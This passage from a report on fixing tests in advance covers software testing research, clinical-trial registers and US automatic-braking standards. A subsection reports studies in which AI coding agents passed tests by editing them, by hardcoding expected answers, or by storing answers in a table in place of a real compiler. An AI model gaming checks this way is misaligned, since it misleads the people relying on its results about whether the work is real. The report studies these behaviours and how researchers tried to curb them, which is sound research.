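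The team could also keep the old rule and lower the top speed in the requirement to 35 mph, at which the car already stops. That might be reasonable if the company limits the car to slow streets. It might also be the quickest way to pass before a deadline. Either way, the final documents would show a requirement, a matching test and a passing result. A reader would need the earlier versions to know that the car had once failed at 40 mph.

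Mistakes of this kind have killed people. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software behaved much as its designers had specified. They had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react quickly.

### How this compares with a trial register

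Trial registers and software test plans can both change. They differ mainly in who sees the changes and what happens to the failures.

| Practice | What is fixed | When | Who can see it | Can it change? | Must failures be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-trial registration | Treatment, main outcome, planned number of patients | Before the first patient enrols | Anyone | Yes, but the old versions stay public | US law requires many trials to post results, good or bad, usually within a year |
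| Formal test plan | What to test, how, and the pass marks | In stages, from requirements to the start of testing | The developer, and often the customer or regulator | Yes, with a record | Yes, within the project |
| Acceptance test in a contract | Tests and pass marks | Usually when the parties sign | The parties to the contract | If both sides agree | To the customer |
| Test-driven development | One expected result at a time | Minutes before the code | The programming team | At any time | No |
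| DO-178C | Plans and objectives first, then tests based on requirements | Plans before development, tests before approval | The company, and the authority on request | Yes, with fresh verification | Problems still open at approval |

The practices treat failure differently because they have different purposes. A drug trial tests whether a finished product works, so an unwelcome result is as informative as a welcome one. During development, a programmer uses a failed test to decide what to do next, so limiting her to one run would make no sense. Needing 40 attempts to make the function brake at exactly 15 metres doesn't make the finished function worse, provided that the code is sound and she hasn't simply written the answers to her tests into it.

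The number of attempts matters more when an outsider uses the result as evidence, especially if the result depends partly on luck, as it would in a track test with a car and a dummy. Formal records of failed tests help, but a company may show them only to its customer or the regulator. The drug register makes each planned trial public before anyone knows the result, so if a company registers ten trials and publishes one, readers can at least see that there were nine others.

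Most software teams already keep something close to the dated record that a register needs, because their version-control systems store each change to a test or to code with its author and time. Eclipse S-CORE works in public, so an outsider could look up when a contributor changed a pass mark. A carmaker's history is normally private, and the company could rewrite it, so a regulator relying on the dates would need its own copy from the day the company wrote the tests.

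## Whether writing tests first improves software

Most research on writing tests first concerns test-driven development. Companies that adopted the practice have reported large gains, but more tightly controlled experiments have mostly found small gains or none. Recent studies of AI systems that write code examine the related question of what happens when the system can see the tests used to judge its work.

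### Four teams at Microsoft and IBM

The best-known evidence in favour is a 2008 paper by Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft and three co-authors. They compared four teams that used test-driven development with four paired teams that didn't, according to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009). The two teams in each pair worked on the same product, used the same programming languages and had the same higher-level manager. No team knew during development that it would be studied.

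| Team using test-driven development | Size of its program (thousand lines) | Defects per thousand lines before release, compared with the paired team | Extra development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM device drivers | 41 | 39% fewer | 15–20% |
| Microsoft Windows | 6 | 62% fewer | 25–35% |
| Microsoft MSN | 26 | 76% fewer | 15% |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 155 | 91% fewer | 20–25% |

Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD* reproduces the defect figures from the paper, and a Japanese slide deck, *Strategy and tactics of building automated testing culture into organization* (2019), adds the program sizes. The slides also show that some of the extra time went into writing tests. The MSN team wrote about 23,000 lines of tests for its 26,000-line program.

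These are big differences on real products. But the teams had chosen the practice themselves, and teams that volunteer for extra discipline may be more careful in other ways too. The time figures are managers' estimates. According to Chang in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, Nagappan pointed out that 35% more time on a year-long project is another four months, "which is huge". He expected lower maintenance costs to compensate, and the teams agreed, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a count of defects.

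Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien found in *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice* that an IBM team's software quality stayed better than before through five years and ten releases of test-driven development. The team wrote its tests before or while it wrote the code, so its success is weak evidence on whether tests need to be written strictly first.

### Experiments with students and professionals

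*The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity* (Rafique and Misic, 2013) pooled 27 studies and found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. In the industrial studies, the quality gain and the productivity loss were both much larger. However, *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (Ghafari, Gross and colleagues, 2020) cites a large review in which the claimed gains were much larger in studies with low rigour, so the industrial results may not mean that the practice works best on real products.

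Many of the studies also compared test-driven development with a weak alternative. In one experiment, pairs of professional programmers who used test-driven development wrote code that was 18% better than the other pairs' code, but they were 14% less productive. The other pairs were supposed to test at the end, but most of them never did, so the experiment mainly compared testing with hardly testing at all.

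*On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming* (Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano, 2005) reports an experiment in which students in Turin wrote a program that keeps score in bowling, adding one small feature at a time. One group wrote the tests for each feature before its code, and the other group wrote them after. The researchers then checked the programs with 105 acceptance tests that the students had never seen.

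Of the 35 students, 24 finished. The test-first group wrote 52% more tests per hour, but its programs were no better, scoring about 2% lower on average than the other group's. It also delivered 28% more features per hour, though that difference could easily be due to chance with so few students. Minimum quality was higher among students who wrote more tests, whether or not they wrote the tests first.

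*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) repeated this kind of comparison on a larger scale, with 12 experiments and 411 people at eight universities and four companies. Participants had two and a half hours for each small task and were scored on the percentage of the researchers' tests that their program passed. Test-first programs scored about 7 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher. This is consistent with no difference, but it makes more than a very small average gain unlikely among people like these.

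Results varied widely between experiments. Test-first scored 17 points higher at one company, based on only 14 scores, and 29 points lower at one university, based on 87. Professionals' scores fell more with test-first than students' did. But none of the participants had used test-driven development before, and average scores were mostly between 25 and 50 out of 100, so many were struggling with the task itself.

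Defenders of writing tests first reply that it takes time to learn, which seems fair. Ghafari and colleagues say the benefits tend to appear only after an initial investment, and that few studies recruit experienced users. They also cite an experiment that followed students for five months and found that the practice led to more tests but had no significant effect on quality or productivity. Experienced users are hard to find. Other researchers watched 2,443 developers over two and a half years and found strict test-driven development in only 2.2% of the sessions in which someone ran a test.

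### The order of testing and the size of the steps

If order makes so little difference, something else may explain the gains at Microsoft and IBM. In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the parts of test-driven development. They trained 39 professionals at two companies, gave them programming tasks, recorded the work, and divided it into short cycles of coding and testing. For each of 82 pieces of work, they measured how long the cycles were, how much their length varied, how often the test came first, and how much of the effort went into tidying the code.

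Short, steady cycles were associated with better programs. Programs written in cycles averaging 8 minutes scored up to 14 points higher out of 100 than those written in cycles averaging about 50 minutes, the longest in the data. Whether tests came before code explained so little of the difference in quality that the researchers' best statistical model left it out. More tidying of code was associated with worse programs, perhaps because people added untested features while they tidied.

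This was an observational study, so the better programmers may have worked in shorter steps. The model explains only about 12% of the variation in quality. The programmers put the test first in only a third of their cycles on average, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of always doing so.

Still, it fits the other results. Test-driven development may help mainly because it makes people work in small steps and check each one, which they could also do by writing each test just after the code. Track tests fixed years before a car exists would not make engineers work this way, but simulated versions that they could run every hour might.

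### AI coding agents that can see the tests

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code on its own. Researchers can give an agent the same task with and without the tests, then inspect everything it did.

Supplying good tests seems to help a lot. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave their system 500 real problems from open-source software. It solved 94.3% when it had tests written by human developers, and 68.0% when it had to write its own. Where its own tests all reproduced the fault correctly, it solved 93.3%, so the main difficulty was writing valid tests. But the 94.3% was measured on the same tests the system worked from, so we can't tell how its repairs would do on others.

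Telling an agent to follow the steps of test-driven development seems less useful. *TDAD* (2026) reports that an ordinary agent's repairs each broke an average of 6.5 previously passing tests, and argues that agents need to know which tests to check more than how to do test-driven development. Agents' own tests may not add much either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen and Peng, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files but fixed nearly as many problems as the top-ranked model. When agents did write tests, the files contained more commands to print values than checks that the values were right.

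An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that identifies prime numbers to answer that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

On realistic problems with one altered test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. On smaller, self-contained problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the time. More recently, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that on these smaller problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible versions, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%.

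These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the tests could not be passed honestly. Cheating was much rarer when an honest solution existed. Three engineers inspected 800 TDFlow runs and found seven cases of cheating.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies:

- Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the honest versions of the problems.
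- Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance. It stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised a test.
- Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9% on problems where two tests contradicted each other. The same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

On average across all the models, allowing several attempts raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

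A problem appears in larger programs even when agents don't cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that used the same features together, as a real user would, and required nothing beyond the instructions.

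All the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and it could group results, but it couldn't group results from joined tables. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with program size. Among the worst runs (the 90th percentile), it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

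Deliberate exploits were rare, but in one case an agent that was supposed to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) instead stored the expected answers in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The system had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but discarded it because the table scored higher.

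Showing the agents more tests didn't reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. A human team building to a published list of tests could have the same problem without being dishonest, by making each listed case work and paying less attention to how the cases combine.

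### What the studies leave out

Most of the controlled experiments used small programs, and the researchers supplied clear requirements. In the Turin experiment, for example, each feature of the bowling program came with a short description. Much of the difficulty with driving software is deciding what the car should do, such as how much room to give a cyclist who wobbles beside a parked van. Planning a test early might help by exposing vague requirements, but experiments that supply clear requirements can't measure that benefit.

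None of the studies measures rare, dangerous failures either. Suppose one team's braking software fails in one pedestrian encounter in 10,000, and another team's fails in one in a million. If researchers tested both on 105 random encounters, the same number as the tests in Turin, the worse software would pass them all about 99% of the time. The study would then report no difference, even though one product fails a hundred times as often as the other. Defect counts can also give a misspelt menu label the same weight as a brake failure.

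The evidence therefore supports only the claim that teams that test as they go, in short steps, probably write ordinary software with fewer faults. It doesn't show that writing the tests *first* makes software safer. Supporters of fixed test plans for cars also argue that a dated plan stops a company from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results. These experiments didn't test that claim, so their disappointing results don't count against it.

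A closer software equivalent may be Cleanroom, which Erdogmus and colleagues contrast with test-driven development. In Cleanroom, the tests exist before the code, but they mirror how people are likely to use the program. Writing them is completely separate from programming, so a programmer's misreading of a requirement is less likely to end up in the tests too.

Aviation combines strict software testing with a good safety record, but that record is little evidence for writing tests first, because DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, doesn't require engineers to write tests before code. If the standard deserves credit for safe airliners, careful requirements and independent checking are more likely reasons than writing tests first. This is an inference from the rules, and no experiment here confirms it. Trained pilots and regulators' power to ground a whole fleet after a crash may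 also help explain why airliners are safe.

There is some indirect evidence that the organisation behind the software matters. Chang reports that Nagappan and two colleagues predicted which parts of Windows were prone to failure from the structure of the teams that built them. About 85% of the parts they flagged were failure-prone, and they flagged about 85% of the parts that were. These predictions were better than any based on the code itself, including those based on how much of it the tests had run. The result fits Koopman's view that a regulator should look at how a company works, but it doesn't show that independent testers in particular make the difference.

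The researchers themselves relied on independent tests, which the programmers and agents had not written, to score the programs in Turin, in the 12 later experiments and in SpecBench.

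## Whether a driving test can be fixed before the vehicle is built

A company that publishes its pass marks before it sees any results can't quietly lower them later. But a driving test is much harder to write than a test for a small program, and a car that engineers have tuned to a known test may drive worse everywhere else.

### Counting every attempt

Suppose a car stops for the child-sized dummy in 95% of runs. To pass, it has to stop in all 20 runs the plan requires. If the runs are independent, its chance of passing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

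Suppose the company goes through the whole schedule five times and reports the best result. The chance of failing one schedule is 64%, and the chance of failing all five is about 11%. A car that hits one dummy in 20 would therefore give the company a perfect score to publish about 89% of the time. Readers would see 20 stops out of 20 and not the other 80 runs, though all 100 runs would include about five collisions on average.

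The company could have restarted the test each time without lying, plausibly blaming the first failure on a badly placed dummy and the second on a wet patch of track. A regulator that knows about the retries can allow for them. It could permit five tries but require 48 perfect runs in each, which brings the car's overall chance of passing back to 36%. It can't do this for tries it never hears about, so supporters of fixed plans want a public register as well as a date.

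The arithmetic changes if the runs aren't independent. If the car fails only when the sun is low, it might pass all 20 runs on a cloudy morning and fail most of them at sunset, so the company could pass every time by choosing when to test. The plan therefore has to specify the conditions as well as the number of runs. Retries can be legitimate. If engineers find and repair a fault after the second schedule, the third tests a modified car, so a reader needs to know which software version each schedule tested.

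A fixed plan also gives engineers a target. For example, it might require a car travelling at 40 mph on an unlit road to stop for a pedestrian. The company would then need sensors that can detect someone in dark clothes from well over 30 metres away, and would have to choose them years before the first car leaves the factory. If it learned of the requirement only a year before launch, it might have to redesign the front of the car.

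### A braking test written ahead of the cars

The United States has already written a demanding test well before most cars could pass it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set out FMVSS No. 127, which requires nearly all new cars built from September 2029 to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. On a track, the car must not touch a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and it must not touch a pedestrian dummy in daylight or in the dark. It also must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or for parked cars on either side of its lane. The agency estimated the standard would save at least 362 lives a year.

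None of the 11 cars in NHTSA's 2020 research could pass every test, and carmakers petitioned for a lower pass mark that allowed contact at up to about 6 mph. NHTSA refused in November 2024, estimating that the change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians and one more death each year. The agency had based its pass mark on injuries rather than on what the companies' cars could do, and the companies had to argue for a lower one in public.

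Several companies also asked for the standard to accept a car that met the target in at least 5 of 7 runs, as NHTSA's consumer ratings programme had. NHTSA replied that repeat runs suit new or developing technology, but that a mature technology should pass first time, and every time if the agency repeats the test. The table shows the chance of passing under different rules, assuming the runs are independent.

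| Rule | Car that fails 5% of runs | Car that fails 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a single run | 95% | 80% |
| Pass at least 5 runs out of 7 | 99.6% | 85% |
| Pass 7 runs out of 7 | 70% | 21% |
| Pass 20 runs out of 20 | 36% | 1% |
| Pass 20 out of 20, best of five tries | 89% | 6% |

For the worse car, a single run is only slightly stricter than having to pass 5 out of 7 runs. Most of the strictness comes from the agency's freedom to repeat the test, because a company can't know whether its car will face one run or seven.

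NHTSA used a more lenient measure when it argued that the standard was practicable. It tested six cars from the 2023 model year and said that one had avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every condition. In the hardest condition, where both vehicles travel at 50 mph about half a second apart and the one in front brakes, that car avoided contact in two of five runs. A car with a 40% chance of avoiding contact in each run has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in five, so "at least once" is the same kind of measure as reporting the best of five schedules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised a similar objection. NHTSA replied that nobody had designed this car to meet the standard, that it cost less than the average new car, and that companies had five years to improve.

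The share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle at 43.5 mph in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years, according to Insurance Institute for Highway Safety figures quoted by NHTSA. But in November 2026 the agency proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency feared that manufacturers would be unable to certify some cars, and therefore unable to sell them, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.

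*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The group also found it odd that the same department was hurrying driverless cars onto the road, since they too depend on automatic braking. The press release gives no test figures, and the present administration generally wants fewer rules, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay is due to engineering.

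The delay shows a problem with fixing the deadline in advance more than with fixing the test. The proposal would change the deadline, clarify the tolerances on test speeds and add a procedure for checking malfunction warnings. For now it would keep the no-contact pass mark, although NHTSA is asking for evidence on whether companies can meet it. Six months after publication, the agency had already corrected the scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars, because it was harder than intended for very narrow vehicles. Anyone can compare the versions of the standard and read the reasons for each change, much as they can with a drug trial's register entry.

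### What nobody can write down in advance

Emergency braking is an easy case because everyone agrees that a car should not hit what is in front of it, but there is no agreed definition of safe driving in general. Suppose a test requires the car never to cross a solid line in the middle of the road. If a delivery van blocks the lane for ten minutes, a sensible driver waits for a gap and goes round it. The test would fail a car that did this and pass one that stayed behind the van. The test could include an exception for parked vans, but it would then need others for fallen branches, cyclists and police officers waving traffic through.

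Even "recognise a pedestrian" has no complete specification. A pedestrian might be pushing a bicycle, kneeling to tie a shoelace or wearing a carnival costume, while a person shown on the side of a bus might be only a picture. Engineers can't write a rule that covers all these cases, so they train a neural network on a very large number of labelled pictures and rely on it to generalise. The braking standard avoids this difficulty by specifying a dummy, including its size, posture, colours and radar reflection. Testers can check exactly whether a car stops for that dummy, but the result is weaker evidence of whether it would stop for a person in a carnival costume.

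In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. Federal investigators found that the software kept reclassifying her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside marked places. Someone writing a test plan before the car was built might have made the same assumption and put every dummy on a crossing.

A short driving test works better for people than for software because examiners already know how people tend to go wrong. Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that we trust a new driver both because she passed the exam and because she is human, so we can extrapolate from an hour's drive. If she stops properly at six red lights, nobody needs to check whether she would stop at one with a sticker on its casing. Software can fail in ways that no examiner would think of, so a test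 plan for it needs far more cases, and the people writing the plan are less able to guess which ones.

Some of those cases come to light only after launch. Robotaxis have driven into closed freeway lanes, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency crews. In July 2026 Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called on companies to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, noting that firefighters don't bring extra people to an emergency to move cars, according to Claims Journal. When NHTSA considered a driving standard in 2020, it concluded that writing one might be premature, partly because it could measure the wrong thing and give people a false sense of security.

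This is a good reason not to treat any list as complete, but a weaker reason to have no list. The duty to stop for a school bus is in every American driver's handbook, so a regulator could have written that test in 2020. Nobody foresaw the particular way the software would fail it. A company that reran the test after every update would have had a better chance of catching the fault, especially if the test also included a car waiting beside the bus. A regulator can also add new cases in dated editions. Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, makes its tests harder every few years and tells carmakers about the changes well in advance.

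### Cars that know the test

Publishing a test early helps engineers meet it, but it can also encourage them to do little else. NHTSA says of its own ratings that manufacturers "design systems to meet whatever thresholds are set." Before the braking standard, neither the ratings nor a voluntary agreement among 20 carmakers tested a car's braking for a stopped vehicle above 25 mph, although most serious crashes happen at higher speeds. Only 3 of the 11 cars in the 2020 research could avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 45 mph. NHTSA argued that the others fell short because their makers had designed them for the easier tests, not because the technology couldn't do better.

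The cars improved when someone raised the standard, which might be a point in favour of a harder test. But it also means that a good score is mainly evidence of performance at the tested speeds. The Automotive Safety Council, which represents suppliers of safety equipment, opposed the checks for needless braking on similar grounds, arguing that a company could program a car to pass any specific test of this kind.

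Systems that learn from examples can become fitted to a test without anyone intending it. To take invented figures, suppose a company trains its software on 10,000 runs recorded on its own track, in which the official dummy steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph. The software may then fail one run in 1,000 under those conditions, but one in 20 when a real child in a yellow raincoat steps out 14 metres ahead. The engineers would have broken no rule, and the published result would be accurate.

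From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen illegally sold nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. During the test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds, and its steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected signs like these, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

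Regulators set the procedure and limits of the emissions test in advance, and every manufacturer knew them, which is most of what supporters of fixed plans ask for. The regulators failed to catch Volkswagen because they did most of their measuring under the one set of conditions that the car could recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the boot, drove on ordinary roads, and reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and confessed only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

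A driverless car could recognise a test much more easily than a 2009 diesel could. It has cameras all round and can determine its location, and a test track has no other traffic and uses a dummy whose appearance is published. When researchers gave the coding agents described earlier impossible tasks, some wrote software that detected a test and returned the expected answer. There is no evidence that any robotaxi company has done this, but a regulator that relied only on track results would have trouble detecting it.

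### Why American tests have to be exact

A regulator could make it much harder for companies to cheat, or to fit their cars to its tests by accident, by keeping the tests secret, but American law favors disclosure. Under the 1966 vehicle safety act, every federal standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Standards must be objective because companies certify their own cars. A company that has to declare that its car complies, and faces fines when it is wrong, needs to be able to check before it sells the car.

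The leading case on objectivity is the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), in which carmakers challenged an early airbag rule. The rule required a car to protect a crash-test dummy in a 30 mph collision, and the agency had taken its description of the dummy from an engineering society. Carmakers complained that the description was so vague that two dummies could both satisfy it and give different readings in the same crash. The agency partly agreed. It promised to write a better description later and, in the meantime, not to penalise a company whose own test had succeeded if differences between dummies explained the conflicting result.

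The federal appeals court found that insufficient. It held that a test was objective only if it gave identical results under identical conditions and if compliance depended on instruments rather than opinion. According to the Sixth Circuit's later summary, the court declared the dummy requirement invalid and sent the matter back to the agency.

Under the same ruling, the agency may require technology that doesn't exist yet, and NHTSA relied on that ruling to defend the braking standard. So the law allows a regulator to write a test before anyone can build a car that passes, but the regulator can't leave the test vague while it waits to see what companies build.

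In practice, fixing a driving test in advance means publishing it. NHTSA writes the test conditions into the standard and puts more detailed instructions for its testers on its website. It tries to make the conditions realistic, but also to remove variables that would make the results less objective. These aims conflict because much of the difficulty of driving comes from variation, such as glare or worn lane markings, and removing that variation makes the test easier as well as more repeatable.

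Exact tests also go out of date, as the rule about foot-operated brakes did. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, NHTSA wrote that it had never updated some very specific requirements suited to the technology of the 1970s and 1980s.

### The tests NHTSA is planning

NHTSA is now trying to write a driving test under these constraints. According to Unified Agenda entry 2127-AM99, it expects to identify behavioural competencies, which are testable driving abilities such as stopping for a school bus, and to assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The tests would have to cover how and where the company intends the car to drive itself. NHTSA also plans to find measures that predict the safety outcome linked to each competency, and to track the outcomes afterwards. If it succeeds, NHTSA could check whether cars that do well in the test crash less, which nobody can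 do yet for a driving test.

Morrison said the aim is for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements, according to Claims Journal. That would be a big improvement for companies over the "competent and careful" driver standard in the UN rules. But the more a company knows about the test in advance, the more easily it can tune a car to pass it.

Progress has been slow so far. NHTSA was due to publish its first notice in October 2026, in which it would only ask the public how to assess these cars. It doesn't appear to have done so by early December, and Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, doesn't list the notice among the agency's recent actions. NHTSA scheduled a workshop for 1 and 2 December to present its safety research and discuss exemptions, regulation, the state of its guidance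 and the rewriting of old standards. The workshop's programme summary doesn't mention the driving tests by name.

Morrison wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Sidley doubts in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that he will manage it, since even a proposed rule is far off. The history of the braking standard supports this doubt. NHTSA began researching automatic braking for pedestrians in 2011 and adopted the standard in 2024. If the delay goes through, companies will not have to comply until twenty years after the research began, and the standard covers only one driving ability.

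NHTSA is meanwhile funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Robotaxis are already carrying passengers, so any tests will come too late to guide the design of the present fleet, but they could still be fixed before later cars are designed. A test that NHTSA published in 2029 would come before the design of most vehicles that go on sale in the mid-2030s.

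### China's more detailed standard

China is also writing provisions more exact than the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the extra provisions its delegate mentioned in January 2026 are meant to fit China's own regulatory system. China published a voluntary national standard for track tests of automated driving in 2022.

China and the United States want detailed provisions for different reasons. China requires official approval before a car goes on sale, so its authorities can judge a result and companies don't have to decide alone whether they comply. Detailed provisions are still useful there, presumably because they help different test centres reach the same verdict and give officials firm grounds for refusing a car. In the United States no official approves a car before sale, so the provisions have to be detailed enough for companies to judge compliance themselves.

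Companies can tune their cars to China's tests, as they can to any detailed test. But an authority that sees the car before launch can add a test if something looks wrong, whereas NHTSA generally has to wait and open an investigation. China is also not really writing its tests before the cars exist, because its robotaxi companies already run large fleets and officials can draw on that experience.

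### Sealed tests and random draws

A regulator could fix a test without publishing it. In a *sealed test*, it might write the scenarios and pass marks in 2027, lodge a dated copy with an auditor, and open it on the day of the test in 2030. Nobody could change the pass marks to suit the car, and the auditor could count every attempt. The company couldn't tune the car to the listed scenarios, but it would lose the benefit of knowing its target.

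A test stays secret only until the first attempt, because the car's cameras record every scenario for the company. A second attempt at the same scenarios proves little, so the regulator has to keep paying for new ones. Scenarios can also leak, especially if the testing firm also works for carmakers. Secrecy wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests, because its software only had to detect that the car was in a laboratory.

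The legal difficulty is greater in the United States, because a company can't truthfully certify that its car meets a requirement it has never seen. A federal standard could therefore hardly consist of sealed tests. Type approval can use them, because the authority runs or watches the tests and decides before the car goes on sale. The confirmatory tests in the UN rules already work a little like this. NHTSA could also use sealed tests in its star ratings, since the objectivity requirement applies to standards, not ratings.

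A *random draw* from a published family of scenarios is a compromise. Suppose the regulator publishes 8 car speeds, 6 distances at which a pedestrian steps out, 4 kinds of light, 5 sets of clothing and 3 body sizes. This makes 2,880 combinations, and a computer picks 30 of them on the day of the test. Suppose also that a company has tuned its car to succeed every time in 90% of the combinations and fail every time in the rest. If the regulator had published a fixed list of 30, the company could have made sure the 90% included all of them, and the car would always pass. With a random draw, the car's chance of passing all 30 is about 4%.

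The company can still practise all 2,880 combinations in a simulator, but that is harmless, because a car that has learned them all has learned something close to the skill itself. It helps if the family contains few combinations that would never occur on the road, such as a pedestrian who steps out too late for any car to stop.

Whether a draw is objective enough for American law depends on how the pass mark is worded. One version requires the car to pass *every* combination, and the draw only decides which ones the agency checks. The braking standard already does this on a small scale. In one of its tests, NHTSA may choose any gap between 12 and 40 metres and a speed from a published range. It said that it used ranges to make sure the systems worked in varied situations. This approach seems to satisfy the court's definition, because each chosen test is exact, anyone can repeat it, and the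 company knows the whole range in advance.

A car that fails one run in 10,000 somewhere in the family of tests doesn't strictly comply, and no company could be certain that its car was better than that. The alternative is to require a share, for example 98 successes in 100 draws. A borderline car might then pass with one draw and fail with another, which looks a lot like the problem with the unreliable dummies of 1972. The agency could reply that it publishes each draw afterwards, so anyone can duplicate it, and that a company can protect itself by building a car that is comfortably better than the required share. Carmakers already leave such margins for ordinary variation in brakes and tyres. Still, a court might not agree that this lets a company know with certainty whether it complies.

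The EU has already tried publishing a range of test conditions for public roads. After the Volkswagen scandal, it added an emissions test in ordinary traffic, which began to apply to new models in 2017. The rules set limits on conditions such as temperature, altitude and speed, and the tester may choose any suitable route within them. Regulators gave up some repeatability to test this way, and at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because road measurements are less precise. A driving test on public roads would face a similar trade-off, and testers could not stage a child running into traffic there.

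Neither a sealed list nor a random draw covers a hazard that the test writers never imagined. If the family of test scenarios has no dark traffic lights, no draw will produce one. NHTSA faced this problem with cars that brake when there is no hazard, and said it could not anticipate every situation in which this might happen. It kept two published tests for the most common cases and relies on its power to investigate defects for the rest, which lets it look at the facts of each case.

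## How much testing is enough

A regulator that draws its scenarios at random still has to decide how many runs to require. A car that fails now and then could complete thirty perfect runs at a dummy by luck. The useful figure is the highest failure rate a car could have and still plausibly pass every run. Statisticians calculate this rate in much the same way for runs on a track and miles on a road.

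### What a clean record shows

Suppose a fleet has *r* deaths per mile on average, and this rate never changes. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is

*r* = 3 ÷ *n*

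A fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The chance that the tested fleet is safe also depends on what else we know about it, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). A fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit on its death rate down to that level. The national rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), so the fleet would need about 290 million miles.

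If a car on a test track fails each run with probability *p*, its chance of completing *m* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this chance to 5% gives exactly *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rate the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A car that hits the dummy one time in seven has about a 5% chance of passing a 20-run test that allows no hits, and a better chance if the company can retry without telling anyone.

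All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failure, which isn't true of a car that fails only when the sun is low. Test miles on the road also have to resemble the miles the car will drive later. Driving 270 million miles on empty suburban streets shows very little about how a fleet will perform in city centres.

### The 2016 calculation

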